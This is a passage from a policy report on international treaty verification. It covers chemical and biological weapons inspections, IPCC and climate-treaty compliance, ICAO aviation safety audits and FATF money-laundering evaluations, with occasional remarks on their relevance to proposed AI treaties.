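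The remaining disputes are old. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and that the American delegation questioned the term "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes continuing disagreement between states that want easier access to biological materials and technology and states that want to keep the right to refuse exports that might contribute to a weapon.

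Even complete success in December would not give the convention inspectors. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommended that a further working group develop verification measures and report to the review conference after next, in 2032. The draft would also give the convention its first body for reviewing new science and enlarge its secretariat from four people to seven.

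### Industry and the chemical treaty

The BWC obliged its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, and they did for two decades. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections at very short notice with no right of refusal. Many officials in Washington expected the Soviet Union to reject this, as it had rejected most inspections for 30 years, but it accepted in August 1987. American agencies then had to consider Soviet inspectors entering their secret sites, and by 1991 the United States was among the governments asking for slower and more restricted access.

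Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran during much of the 1980s, and against the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988. Western companies had supplied ingredients, often without knowing what they would be used for. Chemical manufacturers did not want the public to associate them with nerve gas, and their trade associations started working with the negotiators. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives from around the world publicly backed a ban.

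From 1988, around twenty governments held trial inspections, many of them in working chemical plants. Inspectors practised checking production records, tracing pipes and taking samples, while managers watched for anything that might reveal a confidential process. Britain ran similar exercises at military sites. The trials showed that inspectors could often determine whether a plant was making a banned chemical without seeing everything in it, so companies could cover a control panel or keep a recipe in a safe. These exercises did much to shape the treaty's rules on confidentiality and restricted access.

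The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is based in The Hague and now has 193 member states. Israel has signed but not ratified the treaty, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

### Schedules and tonnages

The convention bans any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, including chemicals that nobody has invented yet. Inspections require a list, so the convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. It also covers large plants that make other organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to weapons production.

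| Chemicals | Examples | A plant must be declared above | Routine inspections possible above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few uses except as weapons | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | 100 grams a year | Any declared plant |
| Schedule 2: BZ | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | Amiton, PFIB | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: ingredients | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
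| Schedule 3: made in bulk by industry | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled, with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Many pesticides | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other unscheduled organic chemicals | Methanol, urea | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine or protection. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the amounts that trigger declaration and inspection include what a plant uses as well as what it makes. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. A government must declare an ink factory that uses 6 tonnes a year, but the factory will not receive routine inspections. A factory that uses 12 tonnes a year may be routinely inspected.

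Governments also capped the number of inspections. For Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals combined, a country can receive at most three inspections a year plus 5 percent of the number of its declared sites, and never more than 20. A country with 20 sites can therefore receive up to four inspections a year, or one for every five sites, while a country with 1,000 sites can receive at most 20, or one for every 50. There are some 5,000 industrial sites worldwide, and the OPCW has carried out about 240 industrial inspections in a normal year.

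### A routine inspection

The ink factory's government gets at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection. For Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals, it gets five days. A small team arrives with its own equipment, and the managers have up to three hours to explain the plant and its safety rules. The inspection can then last up to four days, compared with one day at a Schedule 3 plant.

Inspectors compare the ink factory's declaration with its purchase records, stocks and sales, a lighter version of the accounting that nuclear inspectors apply to plutonium. If the factory started the year with 2 tonnes of thiodiglycol, bought 12 and has 1 left, it should have made enough ink to account for 13. The inspectors also walk through the plant to check that the reactors, pipes and ventilation fit the declared work. An ink factory would need to explain corrosion-proof vessels and heavy air filtration.

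Inspectors can take samples and analyse them on site. The analysis software can run in a "blinded" mode that compares the sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and hides everything else, so inspectors learn whether a nerve agent is present without learning the company's formula. Before leaving, they give the site's managers their preliminary findings. If there is a discrepancy, the OPCW first asks the government to clarify it.

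### A challenge inspection

Routine inspections cover only declared plants, and Iraq had exploited the same weakness in nuclear safeguards. The convention therefore lets any party demand an inspection of any place on another party's territory, declared or not.

A request for an inspection goes to the OPCW's director-general and its executive council of 41 states. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members, or 31 states, vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous or abusive. This favours the accuser, because the accused government has to find the votes to block the inspection. The nuclear test ban treaty, by contrast, requires a vote to start one.

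The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their landing. While the two sides negotiate the exact boundary, the inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles that leave. The state must let them in within 108 hours of landing, so up to five days can pass between the notice and their entry. They may then stay for 84 hours. The state can cover equipment, switch off computers and limit access to a random selection of rooms, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hides is legal. The accusing state may send an observer.

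No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the OPCW trains for them regularly and American officials have repeatedly accused other parties of breaking the treaty. A government that requests one has to reveal some of its intelligence. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared, and it may demand an inspection in return. The power to inspect can still deter violations, since no one building a secret plant can be sure that inspectors will never come, but the deterrent probably weakens each year that it goes unused. Some AI treaty proposals would extend challenge inspections to data centres.

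### Stockpiles and trade

Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, mostly Russian and American. The treaty's original deadline for destroying them was 2007, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in September 2017. The United States finished on 7 July 2023, after long disputes with communities that did not want incinerators nearby. Inspectors watched the destruction, often staying at the plants around the clock.

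By then the declarations were known to be incomplete. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW had confirmed that Russia's declared stockpile was gone, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. Novichoks were not on any schedule until the parties added them in 2019.

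The treaty also restricts trade with states outside it, much as the Montreal Protocol does. Parties may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with non-parties, and since 2000 the ban has also covered Schedule 2 chemicals. They may export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-parties only if the buyer's government certifies that the use is peaceful. American manufacturers estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, and they lobbied for ratification. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect.

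### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a district outside Damascus. The American government estimated that the attack killed more than 1,400 people, though other estimates were lower. After President Obama threatened air strikes, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to disarm Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships had carried away the last of these by June 2014, while the civil war continued, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons reported the destruction complete in January 2016.

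The attacks continued, with Syrian government forces dropping chlorine from helicopters. In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Chlorine is not on any schedule because industry and waterworks use so much of it, but using it as a weapon is illegal. OPCW analysts also repeatedly found gaps in Syria's declaration. For example, they detected traces of nerve agents at places where Syria had reported none.

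A joint UN–OPCW team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including Khan Shaykhun, and Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in 2017. OPCW members could still act because their organisation decides by majority vote. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible for attacks. Its investigators attributed further attacks to the Syrian air force, and in April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organisation, a penalty no member had received before.

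Inspectors had known for years that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was wrong, but they got into the sites President Assad's government had hidden only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024 and the new government let them in. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). On 9 July the OPCW's executive council restored Syria's vote and approved plans to destroy some of the stock at a site north of Damascus. The council cited a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews.

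### Measurement, politics and commercial secrecy

Chemical and biological weapons differ in what inspectors can count. An army needs tonnes of nerve gas, and tonnes of ingredients, to use it on a battlefield. Bacteria multiply, so a biological programme can start from a vial, destroy its stock before an inspection and grow it again. Meselson estimated that the Sverdlovsk release weighed at most about a gram. A biological treaty therefore could not use schedules based on tonnages like those in the chemical treaty.

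Large programmes still leave traces. UN inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 war found that the country could not account for about 17 tonnes of imported growth medium, the nutrient used to culture bacteria, which was far more than its hospitals needed. In July 1995, after months of questions about it, Iraq admitted to having produced biological weapons. The inspectors had powers that only a defeated country would accept, but they found this evidence through ordinary bookkeeping. Chemical inspectors can miss small quantities, as Salisbury showed. Governments accepted imperfect verification for chemical weapons, but went without verification for biological weapons when the United States rejected it.

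Industry accounts for part of this. Chemical companies helped design the inspections they would face and stood to lose sales if their governments did not join the treaty. The main American drug-makers' association opposed routine visits under the biological protocol. Sampling posed a greater risk to its members than to chemical companies, because a few stray cells can contain a production strain that took years to develop, and anyone who obtains them can grow more. Blinded software cannot prevent this, though analysing samples on site and then destroying them would reduce the risk.

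The order of the negotiations probably mattered as much as the difficulty of measuring biological work. A government that wanted a chemical weapons ban in 1992 had to accept inspectors too. By 2001 the ban on biological weapons had been in force for 26 years, and a government could refuse the verification protocol and keep the ban. The difficulty of measuring biological work is a good reason not to copy the chemical inspections plant by plant, but it does much less to explain why the OPCW has around 500 staff and a scientific advisory board while the BWC has four staff and no such board.

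## Climate change

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, gives governments a scientific body of their own, which the parties to the biological weapons treaty lack. No other danger has been assessed as thoroughly and regularly. The climate treaties that followed require states to report their emissions and let experts check the figures. No state has been penalized under them for emitting too much.

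### How the IPCC writes a report

The UN's weather and environment bodies, WMO and UNEP, founded the IPCC, and its 195 member governments run it. They choose the reports, approve the outlines and elect a bureau of scientists to lead the work. A full assessment takes five to eight years, according to *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025). Three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to cut emissions. Unpaid volunteers write the reports by assessing published research.

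Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), governments have a say at nearly every stage of a report. Governments, observer organisations and the bureau nominate authors, and the bureau selects them. It looks for a range of scientific views and at least one author from a developing country. Experts review the first draft, usually for eight weeks, and then governments and experts review a second draft. Governments comment once more on the summary for policymakers, the short document that most officials read. After the report is finished, the panel publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

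Authors also grade their certainty on a common scale. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent and "extremely likely" at least 95 percent.

### Approval, line by line

Governments then meet the authors for about a week to approve the summary line by line. The text appears on a screen, delegates propose changes, and the meeting moves on once nobody objects. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters. Governments accept the chapters without debating each line, though the authors may have to adjust them afterwards to match the approved summary.

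Hughes (2024) found in *The Politics of Approval* that about 30 governments carry out most of the work of approving IPCC reports. When governments approved the three main reports of the latest assessment in 2021 and 2022, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59 percent of the recorded interventions. Many smaller countries send a single delegate, who cannot follow several side meetings at once.

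Some of the changes clarify the text and others weaken it. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia tried to weaken the finding that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, but the phrase stayed in. In 2014 governments could not agree on how to group countries when showing who emits what, so four figures and the related paragraphs were dropped from the summary. In 2022 Saudi Arabia asked seven times for the word "unabated" in passages on cutting emissions, which would allow for fossil fuels with carbon capture. That year's summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval, and Hughes suspects that some governments wanted it to be hard to use.

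Governments find it hard to dispute a finding in treaty talks after approving it word by word. The IPCC (2024) describes their endorsement as "underpinning the report's authority", and Velasco and colleagues also credit line-by-line approval with winning political support. The resulting compromises in wording seem tolerable, since anyone can still read the chapters.

The larger drawback of consensus is delay, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) needs it for its schedule as well as its summaries. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, the current climate treaty, countries review their collective progress every five years in a global stocktake. The next one ends in late 2028. Many rich countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three IPCC working group reports by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time, arguing that haste would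 harm the science and make it harder for some countries to take part (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*).

The bureau chose the authors only in August 2025, and a government with one climate official cannot easily review three long reports in a few months, so the objection has some merit. But the delay also suits oil exporters, who would face a stocktake without new findings on how to cut emissions. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that governments meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 failed for the sixth time to agree on dates. On 4 December they agreed on a 2027 budget but put off the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The panel's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that finishing by the end of 2028 required a decision in 2026. The ozone treaty's text fixes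 the interval between assessments, which avoids this argument.

### Three treaties and the assessments before them

| IPCC assessment | Finding on human influence | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Too early to separate the warming from natural variation | 1992 convention: aims and reporting |
| 1995 | A "discernible human influence" | 1997 Kyoto Protocol: binding targets for industrialised countries |
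| 2001 | Likely the cause of most recent warming | The United States rejected Kyoto; others went ahead |
| 2007 | Very likely the cause | 2009 Copenhagen Accord: voluntary pledges |
| 2013–14 | Extremely likely the main cause | 2015 Paris Agreement: targets that each country sets itself |
| 2021–23 | Human influence is "unequivocal" | 2023: first global stocktake |

Emissions targets went from binding to voluntary even as scientists became steadily more certain. Better evidence helped start negotiations but did not determine how strict the resulting agreements were.

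The 1990 report gave negotiators a common account of the science for the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments opened for signature in Rio in 1992. The convention aims to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but does not define "dangerous". It obliges every party to report its emissions. It also set industrialised countries the aim of returning their emissions to the 1990 level by 2000, but this was not a firm duty, and the United States and Canada missed the target by a wide margin.

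At a conference in Berlin in spring 1995, governments decided to negotiate binding limits. The IPCC finished its second assessment that December, so the report strengthened a decision governments had already made. Hughes recounts that the Saudi delegation objected repeatedly at the approval meeting in Madrid while exchanging notes with Don Pearlman, an industry lobbyist.

By 2015 governments were asking the IPCC for science to support a goal they had already chosen. Small island states had campaigned to limit warming to 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level, a target few scientists had studied. The Paris Agreement adopted 1.5°C as an aspiration, and the Paris conference invited the IPCC to report on that target. The IPCC's 2018 report made 1.5°C the figure most people now use to judge climate policy.

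### Kyoto and the 1.3 penalty

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their combined emissions to at least 5 percent below the 1990 level, on average, over 2008–2012. Each had its own target, and a country that exceeded its target could buy permits from one that had emitted less than its target allowed. Developing countries had no targets. President Clinton signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, where opponents objected that China and India were exempt. President Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol took effect in February 2005, after Russia ratified it.

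Kyoto's compliance committee had two branches of ten members each. The facilitative branch gave advice, while the enforcement branch ruled on whether an industrialised country had met its target and kept proper accounts. Teams of experts reviewed each country's figures and could refer problems to the committee. A country that missed its target had to submit a plan for catching up and could not sell permits. It also owed 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of excess:

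next allowance = next target − 1.3 × excess

Suppose a country may emit 500 million tonnes over five years but emits 550 million. Its next five-year target is reduced by 1.3 times the 50 million excess, or 65 million tonnes, so a target of 480 million becomes 415 million. The extra 30 percent is equivalent to interest of about 5.4 percent a year over five years, and was meant to discourage countries from delaying cuts.

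A country could avoid the penalty for missing its Kyoto Protocol target by negotiating a looser target for the next period or refusing to take one. Japan and Russia took no target after 2012. The amendment setting targets for 2013–2020 entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period. Penalties could be legally binding only if the parties amended the protocol to make them so, and they never did.

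The enforcement branch did get some governments to correct their emissions accounts. It suspended Greece from permit trading in 2008 because of faults in its accounts, and restored its rights later that year after Greece fixed the faults. Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine went through similar suspensions. Governments complied because they wanted to trade and the corrections were cheap.

Canada had promised to cut emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level, but in 2009 they were 17 percent above it. Its government estimated that buying enough permits to comply would cost about C$14 billion. In December 2011 Canada gave the required year's notice of withdrawal, and it left on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the first period ended. The enforcement branch therefore had no chance to apply the 1.3 penalty to Canada, the country most likely to incur it.

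All 36 countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol complied with it, according to a 2016 study by Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen. Nine of them had emitted more than their targets and made up the difference with permits. Many of the others had needed little effort, because emissions in Russia and eastern Europe had collapsed with Soviet industry in the 1990s, before the protocol existed.

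### What Paris requires

Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target, called a nationally determined contribution. Countries are legally bound to submit a new target every five years and to take domestic measures aimed at achieving it, but not to reach it. On the last day of the Paris conference, American officials noticed that under the draft text rich countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets. They insisted on "should", and the secretariat read out the change among a list of typing corrections. President Obama could then join the agreement without asking the Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes.

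The duty to report applies to nearly every country, whereas Kyoto's strict accounting rules applied to industrialised countries. Every two years, governments must publish an inventory of their emissions and describe their progress towards their targets. The poorest countries and small island states may report less often. International experts check each report for errors and omissions, and other governments can then question the country in an open session. The experts are not allowed to judge whether a target is ambitious enough.

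Under the agreement, a committee of twelve experts handles compliance in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. It can open a case when a country fails to submit a target or a report, but not when a country misses its target. Even when it opens a case, it can only talk to the government, suggest sources of help and publish its findings.

A government that ignores the rules therefore mainly risks embarrassment. That risk may be enough to make it comply where voters, courts or investors care about the target, but it puts little pressure on a government that opposes the agreement itself.

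### The American withdrawal

The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, a year after giving notice. It is the only country to have quit. It has now done so twice (Schonhardt, 2026, *So long, Paris*), having first left in November 2020 and rejoined under President Biden in February 2021.

The United States is also leaving the 1992 convention, which no other country has tried to do. It gave notice on 27 February 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the official notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Until then it is still a party and must report its emissions. It failed to do so in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether a president acting alone can withdraw from such a treaty. Lawyers also disagree about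 whether a later president would need a new Senate vote to rejoin.

President Trump announced in January 2026 that the United States would leave the IPCC. The IPCC is a panel of governments with no treaty of its own, so it has no withdrawal procedure, and leaving in practice means no longer taking part. American delegates had already missed the March 2025 meeting, which was the country's first absence since 1988. The government nominated no authors for the next assessment, although 55 people at American institutions are working on it by other routes. The government has also stopped paying, after providing around 30 percent of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history.

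### Emissions and warming in late 2026

The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024. The figure is from UNEP's latest report on the gap between climate goals and policies, summarised in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8 percent a year from 2016.

Current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and countries' pledges to about 2.6°C, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had estimated that pledges would lead to 2.3–2.5°C and that the US withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of progress.

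UNEP now considers warming above 1.5°C unavoidable. Even in its most ambitious scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C before falling, and emissions must be 45 percent below the 2025 level by 2035. Governments' pledges would cut them by 11–15 percent if fully met. That would leave emissions in 2035 16 billion tonnes above the level the scenario requires, and 6 billion above a path that stays below 2°C, according to UNEP's summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Only about two-thirds of countries had submitted new pledges, although this is one of the few things the agreement requires of them.

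### Why governments accepted so little enforcement

Cost is an obvious explanation. CFCs were a small product line for a few chemical companies, while fossil fuels still supply around four-fifths of the world's energy. A penalty strong enough to change a government's energy policy would affect the country's drivers, farmers, steelworkers and taxpayers, and the government could lose an election over it.

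Economists add that each country has a reason to leave emissions cuts to others. In a simple example, ten identical countries can each cut one tonne of emissions for $50, and each tonne avoided prevents $200 of damage, or $20 per country. A country that cuts alone pays $50 to save itself $20. If all ten cut, each pays $50 and saves $200, a gain of $150. But a country that does nothing while the other nine cut gains $180. Each country is $30 better off not cutting, whatever the others do, so only a penalty of more than $30 would make cutting the better choice. The United States did not have this incentive over ozone, because it expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did.

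Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger disputed this account in 2020, finding little evidence that governments hold back because others are free-riding. They argued that climate policy depends mostly on fights within each country between the industries that would lose and those that would gain. This fits the way American policy has reversed with each change of president. But the US Senate was clearly worried about both free-riding and cost in July 1997, when it voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that set new limits for rich countries alone or would seriously harm the economy.

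The number of emitters is a weaker explanation. Billions of cars, boilers and cows are harder to regulate than a few dozen CFC plants, but China, the United States, India, the European Union and Russia together produce roughly 60 percent of emissions. Measurement is also not a serious barrier to penalties on carbon dioxide from energy. Robbie Andrew of the Norwegian climate institute CICERO told Carbon Brief that outsiders can "get pretty close" to official American figures using energy data. Emissions from farming and land use are much harder to estimate.

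Oil, coal and car companies also paid for campaigns that exaggerated the doubts about climate science. In a 1998 plan, the American Petroleum Institute defined victory as the point when average citizens "understand" the uncertainties. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in 2023 that Exxon's own scientists had been predicting global warming fairly accurately since the late 1970s. The campaigns probably delayed American policy by years. They explain less about Canada, which accepted the science but still left Kyoto, or about China and India, which refused binding targets mainly because rich countries had caused most of the warming and had more money to deal with it.

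Cost and free-riding together explain the most, because they also explain which rules governments accepted. States agreed to count their emissions, which costs little, but rejected penalties for failing to cut them.

### The case for voluntary targets

Defenders of Paris argue that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members. Kyoto's second round of targets covered only about 15 percent of world emissions. About 200 countries have formally adopted the Paris Agreement, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, and no other country has followed the United States in leaving. Projections of warming have also fallen since around the time of the Paris conference, when they were 3–3.5°C. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, and that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted.

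It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the agreement. Solar panels became cheap largely because of German subsidies and Chinese factories, both of which came before Paris. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 that good compliance with a treaty may only mean that it requires little more than governments would have done anyway. The defence is still right about Kyoto, whose penalty led no country to cut emissions and gave Canada one more reason to leave. Voluntary targets were probably the most that governments would accept in 2015, but they have not been enough to meet the agreement's goals.

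Some economists would use tariffs to enforce climate policy. William Nordhaus proposed in 2015 that countries with strong climate policies form a club and charge a tariff on imports from everyone else, much as the ozone treaty restricted trade with non-members. Since January 2026 the European Union has applied a charge for the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement, aluminium and some other goods. The charge protects European firms that pay for their own emissions, but it does not penalize countries for missing their Paris targets. Trade threats can also work against climate rules. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against supporters of a plan to cut emissions from shipping, and governments postponed the decision.

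Courts may add some pressure. In a non-binding opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice said that states must set targets reflecting their highest possible ambition and make serious efforts to meet them, and that a state that breaches its climate duties may owe compensation. It also said that some of these duties bind states outside the climate treaties, which would include the United States after February 2027.

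## Audits in aviation and finance

A government that reports badly under the climate treaties risks little more than embarrassment. In aviation and finance, foreign regulators and banks use audit reports to decide whether to admit a country's airlines or handle its payments. Each regulator or bank makes its own choice, whereas the Montreal Protocol requires its parties to restrict trade with countries outside the treaty. Under some proposals for AI, governments would be certified in a similar way to aviation and finance.

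### How aviation standards are made

Fifty-two states signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago in December 1944. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency in Montreal with 193 member states. Under the convention, each country must accept the pilot licences and aircraft certificates that another has issued, if the other's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. An airline can therefore fly to dozens of countries without each of them testing its pilots, but passengers depend on inspectors in other countries.

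Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies of international bodies, describes how experts draft ICAO's standards and states adopt them. A commission of 19 specialists passes a subject to one of its 17 technical panels. The draft then goes to ICAO's council of 36 states, which can adopt it by a two-thirds vote. Member states have three months to object, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of them do. As with adjustments to the Montreal Protocol, no parliament has to ratify it.

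A state can still opt out of a new standard, but it must notify ICAO within 60 days of the standard's adoption that its own rules will differ. Lawyers call this filing a difference. Other countries may then refuse to accept the state's certificates, so governments have a reason to file few differences and to end them eventually. A government could also ignore the standard without filing anything, and for ICAO's first half-century nobody checked for this systematically.

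### Why the audits began

In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed, killing 73 people. American officials began to ask how well foreign governments supervised the airlines that flew to the United States. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started rating those governments in 1992, according to *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* by the law firm Cozen O'Connor. At ICAO's assembly that year, delegates worried that some states seemed unable to oversee safety, according to *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*.

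ICAO first offered voluntary assessments, but governments with the most to hide had little reason to request them. According to ICAO, its assembly replaced these in 1998 with "regular, mandatory, systematic and harmonized" audits, which began in January 1999. ICAO can inspect and publish its findings but cannot ground an aircraft or fine a government, so FlightGlobal's Warwick overstated the change in reporting that the programme gave ICAO its first "enforcement" powers.

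The first audits covered pilot licensing, flight operations and the condition of aircraft. In 2005 ICAO added the remaining safety subjects, including airports, air traffic control and accident investigation. By January 2025 its audits had covered 187 member states, which oversee 99 percent of international air traffic, according to ICAO. ICAO has also audited the FAA, and The Air Current reported that the auditors found no significant safety concern.

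### An audit, question by question

ICAO's auditors do not inspect airlines. They examine the government body that is supposed to inspect them, using a standard list of questions, 790 in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one of eight elements of a safety system. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives these average scores for 159 states:

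| Element | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| An authority with staff and money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Guidance and tools for those staff | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolution of safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

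Auditors mark each answer satisfactory or not. They leave out questions that do not apply, such as those about aircraft design in a country that builds no aircraft. The score is then

score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

If 700 questions apply to a country and it satisfies 490, it scores 70 percent, close to the world average. Each of the other 210 becomes a finding. The government must submit a corrective plan, acceptable to ICAO, that says who will do what and by when. If ICAO then verifies that the government has fixed 35 of the problems, the score rises to 525 out of 700, or 75 percent. ICAO can check a new law from Montreal, but it usually has to send a team to see whether inspections are taking place. ICAO publishes each country's score.

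Some failures are too dangerous to leave to a corrective plan. ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" when a state lets somebody operate below the minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk. In *Discussions on SSC and CAP*, Singh gives examples from real audits. One country had not flight-tested the radio beacons at two airports since 2019, although its own rules required a test at least yearly. Another had published landing routes without checking them for obstacles. A foreign airline had designed some of those routes in 2013 and strongly advised a survey of the area, but nobody carried it out.

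An ICAO committee has 15 days to confirm or dismiss such a concern. If it confirms the concern, the state has 15 days to respond with evidence, and if the response is inadequate, ICAO notifies all member states. If the concern is still unresolved after 90 days, ICAO tells the public. Between 2022 and 2024, ICAO identified eleven concerns. At the end of 2024, eight of these and one from 2018 were still open, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe, according to ICAO (2025). ATC News' *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* (2026) reports that Zimbabwe has since resolved its concern.

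### From a bad report to lost routes

Other governments can react quickly to an ICAO audit. After ICAO audited Thailand in early 2015 and raised a significant safety concern, Japan and South Korea stopped approving new flights by Thai airlines. The FAA lowered its own rating of Thailand that December. ICAO cleared the concern in October 2017, after Thailand had re-examined its international airlines, but Thai airlines still could not open routes to the United States until the FAA restored its rating in April 2025.

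The FAA puts each country it rates in Category 1 if the country's regulator meets ICAO standards, or Category 2 if it does not. When it downgraded Malaysia, the FAA explained that a regulator can fall into Category 2 because it lacks technical expertise, trained staff, proper records or inspection procedures. The rating applies to every airline the regulator supervises. This is hard on well-run airlines, but it gives them a strong reason to press their government to fix the regulator's shortcomings.

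FAA inspectors reviewed Mexico's aviation authority between October 2020 and February 2021 and found that it fell short of several ICAO standards. In May 2021 the FAA moved Mexico to Category 2. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own flight numbers, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment*.

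The freeze came while Mexican air travel was recovering quickly from the pandemic. *FAA downgrades Mexico safety ratings* reported that the low-cost airline Volaris said it would look for growth at home and in other countries. American airlines could still add flights to Mexico. The FAA sent experts to help the Mexican authority, and in 2023 Mexico's congress changed the aviation law. The FAA restored Mexico's Category 1 rating that September, after 28 months.

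The European Union's penalty is harsher. In January 2004 a charter plane of the Egyptian company Flash Airlines crashed into the Red Sea, killing 148 people, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had already barred the airline, but the passengers had no way of knowing. Since 2006 the EU has published a common list of airlines banned from its airports, and it can list every airline under a weak regulator. It banned all Philippine airlines in 2010, then let the national carrier back in 2013 and the last of the others in 2015.

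### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) applies a similar method to money laundering, or disguising the criminal origin of money. The G7 governments and a few others set up FATF in 1989. It has no treaty, and its 40 recommendations are not legally binding. FATF recommends, for example, that governments make banks identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments. Since 2001 the recommendations have also covered the financing of terrorism. More than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them, most through regional bodies linked to FATF.

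Officials from other countries carry out each evaluation. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes the steps. A team of about five legal, financial and police experts studies the evaluated country's laws, then spends around ten working days there. The team grades the laws against each recommendation and separately grades how well the system works. At least 27 weeks pass between the visit and the full meeting where members discuss the report, and the country can dispute its grades during that time. The members have the final say over the text.

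A country with poor grades usually gets a year to improve. If it has not done enough by then and agrees to a plan to fix the problems, FATF puts it under "increased monitoring", known as the grey list, which it updates every February, June and October. A separate blacklist is for countries that do not cooperate. Evaluators visited South Africa in late 2019, and the country joined the grey list in February 2023 with 22 tasks to complete. FATF removed it in October 2025.

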